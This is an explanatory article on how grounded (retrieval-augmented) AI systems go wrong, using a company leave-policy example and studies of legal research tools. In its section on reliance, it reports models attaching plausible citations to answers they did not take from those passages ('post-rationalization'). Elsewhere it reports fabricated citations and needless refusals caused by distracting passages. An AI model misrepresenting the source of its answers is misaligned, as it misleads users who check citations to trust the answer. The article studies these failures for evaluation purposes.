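# Errors in AI systems grounded in curated document collections

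## What is grounding, and how can a grounded answer be wrong?

Grounding means giving a language model passages from a collection of documents and having it answer from them. Engineers usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question and the model answers with those passages in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Legal publishers sell research tools that work this way with their case-law databases, medical tools answer from clinical guidelines, and companies run similar systems on their own files. These collections are usually curated, meaning someone selects and maintains the documents.

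Without documents, a model gives a closed-book answer, using only what training left in its parameters. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, illustrates how this differs from a grounded answer with a request for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. A model may well have learned that date. For an obscure case, the training data may contain little or nothing, but the model can still produce a realistic-looking year. A grounded system first looks the case up in a database and puts the record into the prompt, so the model can take the date from the record instead of recalling it.

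Answering from memory and answering from a supplied text are somewhat separate skills. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on factual questions answered from memory and 36.2% on fidelity to a supplied document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the two tests are not equally hard, but the fact that the models ranked in opposite order on the two tests is a reason to doubt that a model that answers well from memory will also stick to a supplied text.

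### One question, step by step

Imagine a freight company whose staff can put questions to its personnel documents. An employee asks: "I joined eight months ago. How many weeks of paid parental leave can I take?" Four passages in the collection matter:

- Parental Leave Policy 2026, section 4.1: employees with at least twelve months' service receive 16 weeks at full pay.
- Parental Leave Policy 2026, section 4.2: employees with less than twelve months' service receive 6 weeks at full pay and may take 10 further weeks unpaid.
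- Parental Leave Policy 2023, which the 2026 policy replaced but which is still on file: all employees receive 8 weeks at full pay.
- Sick Leave Policy 2026, section 2: employees who are ill receive up to 6 weeks at full pay in a calendar year.

The right answer is six weeks, under section 4.2 of the 2026 policy.

Before the question arrives, the system has already split every document into passages called chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation for a search service for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each chunk overlapping the next by 400. At those settings, a leave policy of 4,000 tokens becomes nine chunks, and most of its sentences appear in two of them. Splitting can remove context that a passage needs. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 engineering post, gives the example of a chunk that reads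 "the company's revenue grew by 3%" without identifying the company or the quarter. Section 4.2 would lose its year in the same way if the split separated it from the title, which contains "2026".

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system converts the question in the same way and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), where q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. This method can find passages that share no words with the question. In OpenAI's illustration, the query "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, although the two have no keyword in common. It scores only 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares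 more words with the query.

Matching by meaning works poorly for exact strings, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists of results. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about "Error code TS-999". An embedding search may return general material on error codes, while a keyword search finds the exact string. The system may also rewrite the question into search terms or restrict the search to a date range or region.

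The search usually returns more passages than the prompt should hold. A second model, the reranker, scores each passage against the question, and only the highest-scoring ones go into the prompt. In its own tests, Anthropic retrieved 150 passages and kept 20. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results unless the developer asks for more. The developer can also set a minimum score, but this may exclude something useful. If section 4.2 ranks just below the cutoff, the model that writes the answer never receives it.

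The surviving passages go into the prompt with the question and some instructions. The instructions in Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) are typical. They told the model to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages fell short. With a small collection, a developer can skip the search and put every document in the prompt, as Anthropic advised in 2024 for collections under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. This removes the risk of missing section 4.2, but it also guarantees that the 2023 policy is in the prompt.

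The model then writes an answer that depends on the question, the passages and its training. Its training still influences the answer even when it is instructed to use only the passages. Magesh and colleagues point out that when a special legal rule conflicts with a general one, the model may have seen far more text about the general rule in training and may follow that rule over the passage in its prompt.

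Systems attach citations in several ways, and the method affects how far a reader can rely on a citation. The model can write citations as it generates the answer, or the system can produce the whole answer first and then look for supporting documents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) argues that citations added afterwards cannot show where the answer came from, because they played no part in producing it. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a stricter design. The software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs references to them in a fixed format, and the software extracts the quoted text from the document itself. Anthropic guarantees that each reference points to a real passage in a supplied document, but not that the passage supports the claim or that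 the document is still in force.

A citation may also identify only a file, without the passage that supports the answer. In OpenAI's sample response for its file search tool, each citation gives a file's name and identifier but no passage. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the tool returns the retrieved passages only if the developer requests them. An employee who sees "Parental Leave Policy 2026" under the answer still has to find the relevant passage in section 4.2.

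Many newer systems repeat these steps. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the model alternates between reasoning, searching and reading the results until it settles on an answer. For the leave question, such a system might look up the policy, find that entitlement depends on length of service, and search again for the rule on new staff. Searching again can make up for a poor first search, but a mistake in the model's reasoning can send the second search in the wrong direction.

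### What curation adds

With a curated collection, a user can find out where a document came from and who is responsible for it, which is often impossible on the open web. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that Magesh and colleagues tested, searches only the company's own database. The company says that more than 650 attorney editors create and curate this database, which has over 90,000 resources in 17 practice areas. A tool restricted to such a source will not retrieve a forum post or a joke. The freight company has the same advantage to a lesser degree, since its own personnel department wrote every page.

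A document in a curated collection can still be the wrong one for the question. A good collection often has to keep material that is no longer in force. Lawyers need overruled decisions to understand the ones that replaced them, and the freight company needs its 2023 policy in case of a dispute about leave taken in 2024. OpenAI also warns that search results may include text from a file for a short period even after it is removed.

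Applicability is even harder to judge because it depends on facts outside the text. Magesh and colleagues observe that the governing legal rule varies by place and date, and that even a passage from the correct place and date may not apply if a special condition isn't met. Filtering by region or year helps only if someone has labelled the files. A collection can also be incomplete through no one's fault, because a legal question may be too new for any set of documents to settle.

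*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into sixteen types by the step that caused them and explicitly excludes faults in the collection. That is reasonable for engineers debugging software, but an error count based on these types would miss an answer drawn from an outdated policy that the system found, read and summarised correctly.

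### Five failures on the same documents

A list of fewer than sixteen items is enough for someone who reads the system's answers but does not build it. Every item on this shorter list can arise from the leave question.

A retrieval error occurs when the passage needed to answer the question never reaches the model, or when a passage that does not apply displaces it. Suppose the answer is "eight weeks", with a citation to the 2023 policy, because the search missed section 4.2 or the reranker put it too low, and an old rule took its place. The model may have handled the passages it did receive correctly. Leung and colleagues describe a case from their own system, which had to compare the prison sentences of two defendants. The search found both, but the reranker discarded the passage with the eight-year sentence, and the answer named the defendant with four years as the one serving longer.

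Now suppose section 4.2 is in the prompt, but the model adds the six paid weeks to the ten unpaid ones and answers "sixteen weeks of paid leave". This is a misreading, an error in which the prompt contains the right passage but the answer misstates it or draws a wrong conclusion from it. Leung and colleagues found a similar error in an answer that reported a $50 million fall in a company's liabilities. The true fall was $30 million, but the model had added two figures together.

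A retrieval error and a misreading look the same to the employee, who gets a wrong number with a citation under it either way. Jiao and colleagues separate them by asking whether the retrieved evidence was enough to answer the question. If it was, the fault lies in the reasoning. If it was not, they check the query. They attribute the error to the search engine if the query was sound, and to the reasoning that produced the query if it contained a wrong name or an unsupported assumption. Applying this test requires seeing the passages the model received, which many products do not show.

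A third answer reads "six weeks" and cites section 2 of the Sick Leave Policy. The number is right and the cited passage contains the phrase "6 weeks at full pay", but the passage has nothing to do with parental leave. A wrong citation is a citation to a real document that does not support the statement attached to it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for a service that checks answers against source texts, contains one. In one of its worked examples, the claim that the film *Titanic* "was released in 1997" has a citation to a text that gives the year of the shipwreck but no release date, although the other text supplied does give it. The example may show real output or an editor's mistake, but in either case the claim is true and the citation does not help anyone check it.

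A fabrication is a citation of a source, quotation or provision that does not exist. "Six weeks, and under section 4.7 your manager can add two more" would be a fabrication, because the policy has no section 4.7. Grounded tools still produce fabrications. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's research tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Guaranteed pointers like those Anthropic offers rule out links to invented documents, but the model could still write "section 4.7" next to a valid link.

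Some evidence suggests that fabrication is a minor part of the problem once a system is grounded. Among 832 wrong answers to English questions on finance, law and medicine, Leung and colleagues' automatic classifier identified fabricated content as the main error in 34, missed retrieval in 229 and misinterpretation in 178. Besides invented sources, their fabrication category includes invented facts, such as a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient who had been healthy. I would treat the exact counts with caution, because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible step only 57.8% of the time and about the specific error type only 40.3%.

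The last failure concerns abstention, which means declining to answer because the documents do not contain enough information. A system can abstain needlessly or fail to abstain when it should. If section 4.2 is in the prompt and the system replies that it has no information about new employees, it has abstained needlessly. If the employee then asks, "Can I split the six weeks into two blocks?", the system should reply that the policy has no rule on this, and a plain "no" is a missing abstention. Models do infer a negative answer from missing information. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system of Leung and colleagues replied that the company had raised nothing, although the documents contained no information about this.

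*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that returns "uncertain" whenever its estimated probability of being right falls below 0.60. Designers can make such a system more cautious by raising the threshold, which will tend to prevent some answers it should have withheld but also make it withhold some it should have given.

Real answers often combine several of these failures. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool should have declined, but it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a valid citation. A different judge wrote that opinion, and hardly any later court has cited it. Presumably the search matched the judge's first name to the case name. A lawyer who checked only that the case exists would have missed the error.

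### Four properties of an answer

"Is the answer right?" is too blunt a question for these cases. At least four properties are in play.

A statement is correct if it is true, whatever the supplied documents contain, and supported if the passage cited for it backs it up. The standard test of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. It supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, because a reader can do the subtraction.

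The test only works on a complete statement. "He was 25 years old" cannot pass or fail until someone fills in who and when from the conversation. Similarly, "you can take six weeks" has to become "an employee who joined eight months ago can take six weeks of paid parental leave" before anyone compares it with section 4.2. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a statement can be attributable to a source under their test and still be false.

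Faithfulness is whether the supplied passages, taken together, support everything in the answer, regardless of which passages it cites. Reliance is whether the model used the passage it cites. These terms vary between papers. Wallat and colleagues call support "citation correctness" and note that others call it "answer faithfulness". They use "citation faithfulness" to mean that the document both supports the statement and causally contributed to it. Reliance, as defined here, covers only the causal contribution.

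The table sets out some ways in which the four come apart. The last two rows adapt an example from Wallat and colleagues.

| Answer | Correct? | Does the citation support it? | Faithful to the passages? | Did the model use the cited passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six weeks", citing section 4.2, which the model used | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Eight weeks", citing the replaced 2023 policy, the only one in the prompt | no | yes | yes | yes |
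| "Six weeks", taken from section 4.2 but citing the sick-leave policy | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Sixteen weeks", citing section 4.2, which the model misread | no | no | no | yes |
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin", from memory, citing a passage that contains the sentence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same answer from memory, citing a passage on Berlin's nightlife, the only one in the prompt | yes | no | no | no |

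The error in the second row is a problem for anyone who buys a grounded system for its reliability. The answer is faithful and the model did what its designers wanted, but the employee will plan for two weeks of pay that the company does not owe. A reviewer who opens the citation will find that it supports the answer, so only someone who knows about the 2026 policy will catch the error.

Unlike the rest, reliance cannot be established by reading, because a model that did not take its answer from the passage can produce exactly the same output as one that did, as in the fifth row. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for answering first and then attaching a suitable-looking citation. Detecting it takes an experiment. Khan and Bhuyan, for example, pasted four words of a model's own answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model moved its citation for Heath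 Ledger's role as the Joker from an article on Ledger to that summary. A lack of reliance does no immediate harm when the answer is true and the passage supports it, but on the next question the model's memory may be wrong and a suitable-looking passage may still be available.

### Two meanings of "grounded"

In computer science, an answer is grounded if it keeps to the texts that the system supplied, regardless of their quality. Google Cloud applies a strict version of this test, in which the supplied texts must wholly entail every claim and one wrong detail disqualifies the sentence. For example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because only Winslet was in the film. Google Cloud's manual describes the support score as a sign of the response's "overall accuracy", but the score indicates accuracy only if the supplied texts are accurate and applicable.

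Magesh and colleagues explicitly use the legal sense of "grounded", in which an answer's key propositions must make valid references to relevant legal documents, meaning law that governs the question. If the search returns a decision from the wrong jurisdiction, they call the answer misgrounded even if the model reports the decision accurately. They also call an answer misgrounded if it cites an irrelevant authority for a true statement, such as citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the claim that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage.

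An answer can therefore pass the first test and fail the second, as "eight weeks", from the 2023 policy, does. In a legal example, an answer from Lexis+ AI on abortion law applied the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer drew on the description of *Casey* in the linked case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which is real and which no court has overturned. A checker that compared the answer with the linked text would have found little to object to. Conversely, a model that recalls the right rule from training and cites the right case, which the search had failed to supply, would satisfy a lawyer but fail the computer scientist's test.

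The ambiguity also affects what vendors promise. Magesh and colleagues quote a Thomson Reuters official who said that the company's checks "ensure our answers are grounded in good law", which is a promise of grounding in the legal sense. Putting retrieved passages into a prompt can at most encourage grounding in the computer-science sense. Grounding in the legal sense also depends on which passages the search selects. Magesh and colleagues report that three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, counting both false statements and statements that were misgrounded in the legal sense. A checker that only compared answers with the retrieved text would have accepted some of those answers.

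## How do errors arise in searching and in reading?

Retrieval errors and misreadings have different causes, and some changes that improve the search make the reading harder.

### What the search leaves out

A similarity search gives the model only the k highest-ranked passages, where k is a number the developer chose. It ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of whether they are in force or apply to the person asking. Section 4.1, section 4.2 and the 2023 policy all resemble the leave question, so if k is 2, the model may get only the two rules that do not apply.

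Recall at k is the share of questions for which the needed passage is among the first k results. When a question needs several passages, it is the share of those passages that the search finds. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, and their search put the target passage in the top five for 91.0% of 700 answerable questions. For the other 63, the model did not receive the passage, although the wiki had the answer. Larger collections are harder to search. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, searched about 350,000 pages of medical articles and reached a recall of 72.4% at 100 pages and 89.4% at 2,000. Raising k never lowers recall, but it gives the model more text to read, most of it irrelevant.

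These figures also depend on what counts as finding the passage. Test designers usually mark one or a few documents as the right ones for each question and count a miss when the search returns none of them. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, had a language model look for the answer in the retrieved text itself for 858 conversational questions. Among result sets that lacked a marked document, 28% contained the answer anyway with the weakest search method and 72% with the strongest. The answers were often in copies of the marked document, in neighbouring chunks or in documents marked for another question. In one case, the search found a text that explained why glucose meters detect only glucose, which was the question, but the test had labelled that text irrelevant. Researchers who count errors with such labels therefore attribute to the search some mistakes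 that the model made with the answer in its prompt, and the better the search, the larger the share of recorded misses that are false.

Even a passage that the search finds may have lost context when the software cut it from its document, such as the year it applies to or an exception stated elsewhere. Suppose section 4.2 of a leave policy sets the number of weeks of parental leave, and section 9 reads "Section 4 does not apply to agency staff." The sentence in section 9 mentions neither parents nor weeks, so it scores poorly against a question about parental leave, and an agency worker gets an answer that would be right for everyone else.

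Direct measurements of how often dates and exceptions go missing are scarce. The closest evidence is about tables and layout. Chen and colleagues gave a model either text chunks of 512 tokens or images of whole pages, and the images raised its average accuracy on four sets of medical questions from 75.1% to 76.1%. The gain was small and came from a single run, and the model with images also received page summaries, which may account for part of it. One rater reviewed 100 questions that the full system got right and the text-chunk version got wrong. The decisive evidence was in a table for 39 questions, in a figure or diagram for 20, and in text whose layout mattered, such as headings or reference ranges printed beside a paragraph, for 41. The full system could also search repeatedly, so chunking did not necessarily cause all 100 failures.

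### What goes wrong in reading

Passages that nearly answer the question are the most likely to mislead a model. Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about features that the Minecraft wiki documented only after the date of their copy, so the right response was to say that the information was missing. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides (the correct answer is 4). The search returned pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor.

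Each question in that test came with a short scenario about familiar parts of the game. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that matched the scenario but had nothing on the missing fact. When the researchers removed the scenarios, all ten models admitted ignorance more often. When they supplied ten passages instead of five, the models admitted ignorance less often on average. The extra passages from a larger k raise recall but also include more near misses.

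Retrieving documents that are related to a question but don't answer it can also make a model too cautious. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that put the five best-matching abstracts into the prompt. When the relevant document was not among them, two Qwen models tended to conclude that the information did not exist. One declined 74.9% of questions with the abstracts and 22.6% without them, while the other declined 49.8% with them and 4.0% without. Both gave fewer correct answers with the abstracts than with no documents.

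A different problem arises when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about same-day BBC stories and attributed 8.2% of the errors to a model overriding the text it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro the share was 21.2%. Some models replaced a figure in the article with a standard one, for instance giving 4,096 kilometres for 2,500 miles (about 4,020 kilometres). The researchers mention a question on the length of the India–Bangladesh border, for which 4,096 kilometres is the accepted figure, so such an answer is unfaithful to the article but arguably more correct. These attributions are judgments about finished answers and do not prove that prior knowledge caused the errors.

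*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, then shuffled the passage among four others that did not contain the answer. The correct response was to abstain. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which summarizes the results, telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The models were small (one was Llama 3.1 8B), and larger ones may do better. But the task is hard for any model, because the altered passage looks like good evidence and only outside knowledge can show that it is wrong. Telling a model to trust the documents over its memory will prevent some overrides, but it will also make the model more likely to answer "eight weeks" from the 2023 policy.

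A passage's position in the prompt may also matter. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, mention the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long prompt than near its beginning or end. The work they cite is from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models. Comparing prompts with five and ten passages cannot measure the effect of position, because the amount of text changes too.

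### Answering without enough evidence

To separate failures of search from failures of reading, Joren and colleagues defined when the supplied text is enough to answer a question. They call the context sufficient if and only if some plausible answer follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the 2023 leave policy alone would count as sufficient. Contradictory passages count as insufficient unless something in them resolves the contradiction. When a judge model applied this definition to 115 deliberately difficult examples, its labels matched human labels on 93% of them.

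Using that judge, the researchers found wrong answers both when the context was sufficient and when it was not. Models misread sufficient contexts, sometimes by failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. When the context was insufficient, the strongest models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time, mostly because they had already learned the answer. Some of these questions, though, had only two possible answers, and others needed just one extra fact from memory. When the models didn't answer correctly, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

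Experiments disagree on whether supplying documents makes a model more willing to admit ignorance. Joren and colleagues found that adding retrieved text reduced abstention from 84.1% of questions to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Thakur and colleagues found that a single search raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, averaged over 27 models in 40 configurations. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Those used by Joren and colleagues all had answers, so a fall in abstention was partly what a user would want. Thakur and colleagues asked about Minecraft features that the models had probably never seen, and the documents did not contain the answers. The models also differ in age by up to two years, and Thakur and colleagues did not credit a model for denying that the item existed.

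When the models could request up to two further rounds of searching, correct abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B responded after one search that it had no information on an unfamiliar creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage on Magma Cubes. The experiment does not show whether the extra passages or the prompt asking the model to assess them caused the drop in correct abstention.

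Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it should answer. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. A single decision to answer or decline is also too coarse for many real questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* examines questions that the documents only partly cover, such as "How many weeks do I get, and can I split them?", where the model should answer one half and decline the other.

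### A formula for the two steps

A simple model shows how the two steps combine. Let r be the chance that the search retrieves the evidence, q the chance that the model reads it correctly, a the chance that the model abstains when the evidence is missing, and g the chance that it guesses right if it does answer. There are two routes to a wrong answer. Either the evidence arrives and the model misreads it, or the evidence does not arrive and the model answers anyway and guesses wrong:

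wrong answers = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)(1 − a)(1 − g)

Suppose r = 0.85, q = 0.92, a = 0.4 and g = 0.3, which are invented but plausible values. Misreading then causes wrong answers to 0.85 × 0.08 = 6.8% of all questions, and failed searches cause wrong answers to 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 6.3%. The total is 13.1%, about half of it from misreading. The table shows the effect of changing one or two values at a time.

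| Case | Wrong after misreading | Wrong after a failed search | Total wrong | Share from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 6.8% | 6.3% | 13.1% | 52% |
| Better search (r = 0.95) | 7.6% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 78% |
| Better search, worse reading (r = 0.95, q = 0.88) | 11.4% | 2.1% | 13.5% | 84% |
| No lucky guesses (g = 0) | 6.8% | 9.0% | 15.8% | 43% |

Better search lowers the total number of errors, and most of the remaining errors come from reading. Misreadings become slightly more common because the model has evidence to misread on more questions. In the third row, a developer raises recall by adding more passages to the prompt. If the extra passages cut reading accuracy from 92% to 88%, the gain from higher recall disappears.

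The last row is closer to a company's private files than to a public benchmark. A model may have learned the answer to an exam question in training, but it can't have learned the freight company's leave policy there, so nearly every guess is wrong and failed searches cause more errors.

With abstention at a = 0.9 and the other starting values unchanged, raising r from 0.85 to 0.95 slightly increases wrong answers, from 7.85% to 7.95%, because the system now answers questions it would have declined. Right answers also increase, from 78.7% to 87.6%, so the improvement is still worth having.

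The formula leaves out needless abstention and treats r, q, a and g as independent, which the experiments on distraction give reason to doubt. The shift it predicts still appears in practice. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 102 research tasks that required finding papers and combining their figures and tables over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 14.71% of the tasks and failed mostly by not locating the papers. GPT-5.2 completed 39.60%, and a larger share of its failures came from misreading figures or reasoning badly about them. GPT-5.2 got past the search more often, so this larger share does not mean that it was the worse reader.

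### Which step gets the blame?

A wrong answer often has more than one mistake behind it, so anyone counting causes needs a rule. A common rule is to assign the error to the earliest step that made failure unavoidable. Jiao and colleagues, whose test for sufficient evidence appeared in the previous section, first set aside answers that are right in substance but in the wrong format, then assign each remaining failure to the earliest component that made the run unrecoverable without intervention. Suppose an agent finds section 4.1, wrongly concludes that new staff get no paid leave, and therefore searches only for unpaid leave. Section 4.2 never reaches the prompt, but under this rule the error lies in the reasoning that produced the bad query.

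The rule depends on what counts as failure. Jiao and colleagues count every answer that does not match the reference answer as a failure, including abstentions, so a search that misses the evidence usually makes failure unavoidable. For a lawyer or a nurse, however, "I could not find this" may be an acceptable result. By that standard, the model could still have avoided failure by abstaining after a missed search, so the error is attributed to the model. In the starting example, the same answers would then be scored differently, with all 6.3 points of failed-search errors reassigned to the model and its share rising from 52% to 100%.

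Even with a fixed rule, errors can be hard to classify. Suzgun and colleagues asked for the budget per episode of a Canadian television show, which the BBC had given as "less than C$5m", or US$3.6 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two sources with the five-million figure and a third that gave "about $3.6 million", and answered C$3.6 million. They describe this as a failure of retrieval and grounding. But it looks more like a misreading, because the right figure was among the search results and the model appears to have mistaken US dollars for Canadian ones.

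### Three counts that seem to disagree

Three studies from 2026 differ widely on where errors come from. In the medical system that Chen and colleagues studied, 35.9% of errors were retrieval misses, 19.7% occurred when a filter dropped relevant pages, 29.5% were misinterpretations, and 14.9% came from follow-up queries that drifted off topic. In *TASR-RAG*, Sun, Xie and colleagues traced 64.5% of failures to the steps after retrieval and reranking. In the news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues studied, 71.5% of errors came from finding nothing adequate or from using a different source with different details.

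The result from Sun and colleagues is the easiest to misinterpret. Their system answers questions that require several linked facts, and they inspected only failures in which the retrieved documents already included the evidence. They did this to study how their method used the evidence, but it excludes every failure of the initial search. If such cases made up half of all failures, the 64.5% would shrink to about 32% of the whole. Some of the remaining errors are also not misreading in the ordinary sense. A third of the errors after retrieval were "extraction errors", which include answers with a different date format or an abbreviation. Jiao and colleagues would have set some of these aside as format errors.

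The medical shares come from a single rater who gave each error one primary cause, and the categories overlap as worded. A retrieval miss means that no relevant page was in the top 100, which also covers questions whose relevant page was in the top 2,000 until the filter dropped it. This overlap seems to matter, because recall falls by 17.0 points when the filter cuts 2,000 pages to 100, while the first search misses only 10.6 points. One would therefore expect the filter to cause more errors than the search, but the rater attributed more errors to the search. The model received only images of the ten highest-ranked pages and summaries of the top twenty. If the rater counted a relevant page at rank 50 as retrieved, some "misinterpretations" concern pages that the model never received.

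The drifting queries could count as search failures, because they did not retrieve the evidence, or as model errors, because the model wrote them. The search share is 70.5% if they count as search failures, almost the same as for the chatbots, and 55.6% if they don't.

The news study used questions from BBC articles, but the chatbots had to find the answers on the open web, where many sources give different numbers for the same event. One question asked how much tariff revenue the United States had collected in the previous year. The BBC figure was $240 billion, but Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion, based on other reports. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they follow from the source the model used. The BBC also restricts automated access to its site, and three of the six chatbots cited it in fewer than 1% of responses. Both problems are smaller for a company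 searching its own files, although an outdated policy can cause the same kind of error as a conflicting news report.

The results also depend on the mix of models. GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest of the six, answered 69.0% of questions correctly, so it produced about 43% of the 1,497 errors. Three judge models assigned the causes by majority vote. In the 141 cases where all three disagreed, a fixed order of priority determined which cause was assigned.

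Converting the shares into rates over all questions makes two of the studies easier to compare. Chen and colleagues analyzed errors on 1,273 medical exam questions, on which the system scored 79.4%. The chatbots averaged 88.1% over 12,600 answers.

| | Chen and colleagues | Suzgun and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors examined | errors on medical exam questions | all 1,497 errors on news questions | selected failures with the evidence already retrieved |
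| Who assigned the cause | one rater | three judge models | the researchers, by hand |
| Search and source choice, share of errors | 55.6%, or 70.5% with drifting queries | 71.5% | initial search failures excluded |
| Search and source choice, share of all questions | 11.5%, or 14.5% with drifting queries | 8.5% | cannot be calculated |
| Reading and reasoning, share of errors | 29.5% | 19.3%, without formatting errors | 64.5%, with some formatting errors |
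| Reading and reasoning, share of all questions | 6.1% | 2.3% | cannot be calculated |

On these figures the medical system did worse than the chatbots at both steps, which the shares alone don't show. The rates still come from different tasks. Both tests were multiple choice, unlike an employee's question about leave, so a model could sometimes pick the right option without the evidence, and the error counts leave out those cases. The medical model scored 71.4% on the exam questions with no documents at all, and the chatbots scored 51–61% on the US and Canadian news questions with search turned off.

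Rerunning a question with different documents can show where an error arose without relying on anyone's opinion of the transcript. If a system fails with its own search results but succeeds when given the right passage, the search probably caused the error. If it still fails with the right passage, better search alone would not have corrected the answer. Kochergin and Konovalov had small models answer the same questions from the marked documents, from the search results and from no documents. When the search had missed the marked document but the judge found the answer elsewhere in the results, Qwen3-4B answered 62–67% of questions correctly, compared with 1% with no documents.

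## What have tests of legal research tools found?

Legal publishers do not give outsiders the internal access needed to rerun a question with the right passage in the prompt, so independent testers have had to type questions into the ordinary chat window and grade the answers. Magesh and colleagues, a group at Stanford and Yale, tested three commercial products this way in spring 2024. The vendors have since updated or replaced those products, so the error rates apply only to the earlier versions. Still, no later independent test of the leading vendors' research tools appears to show in as much detail how the errors arose.

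### How the 2024 test worked

Two of the products came from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched Westlaw's database of cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles about legal practice written by the company's editors. The third, Lexis+ AI, searched LexisNexis's full repository of law and commentary. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it documents, and told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless it had to.

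They registered 202 queries publicly on March 22, 2024, before running all but one of them, so that they could not choose questions by looking at which ones failed. The queries fell into four categories:

- 80 general research questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?" and bar exam problems without the multiple-choice options.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, one of the regions of the federal appeals courts, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
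- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.
- 30 questions of plain fact, such as who wrote an opinion or when a court decided a case.

The researchers graded every answer by hand, first for correctness. Any false statement, even an immaterial one, made an answer incorrect, but omissions did not. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. They marked an answer as "misgrounded" if its sources did not support it or did not apply, and as "ungrounded" if a key statement had no citation. Finally, they classified each answer as accurate (correct and properly cited), incomplete (ungrounded or without a real answer) or hallucinated (incorrect or misgrounded).

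A fourth person, who had only the written grading instructions, regraded 48 answers and reached the same outcome as the original grader on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. That is good for legal grading, but a second person would still have reached a different outcome on about one answer in seven.

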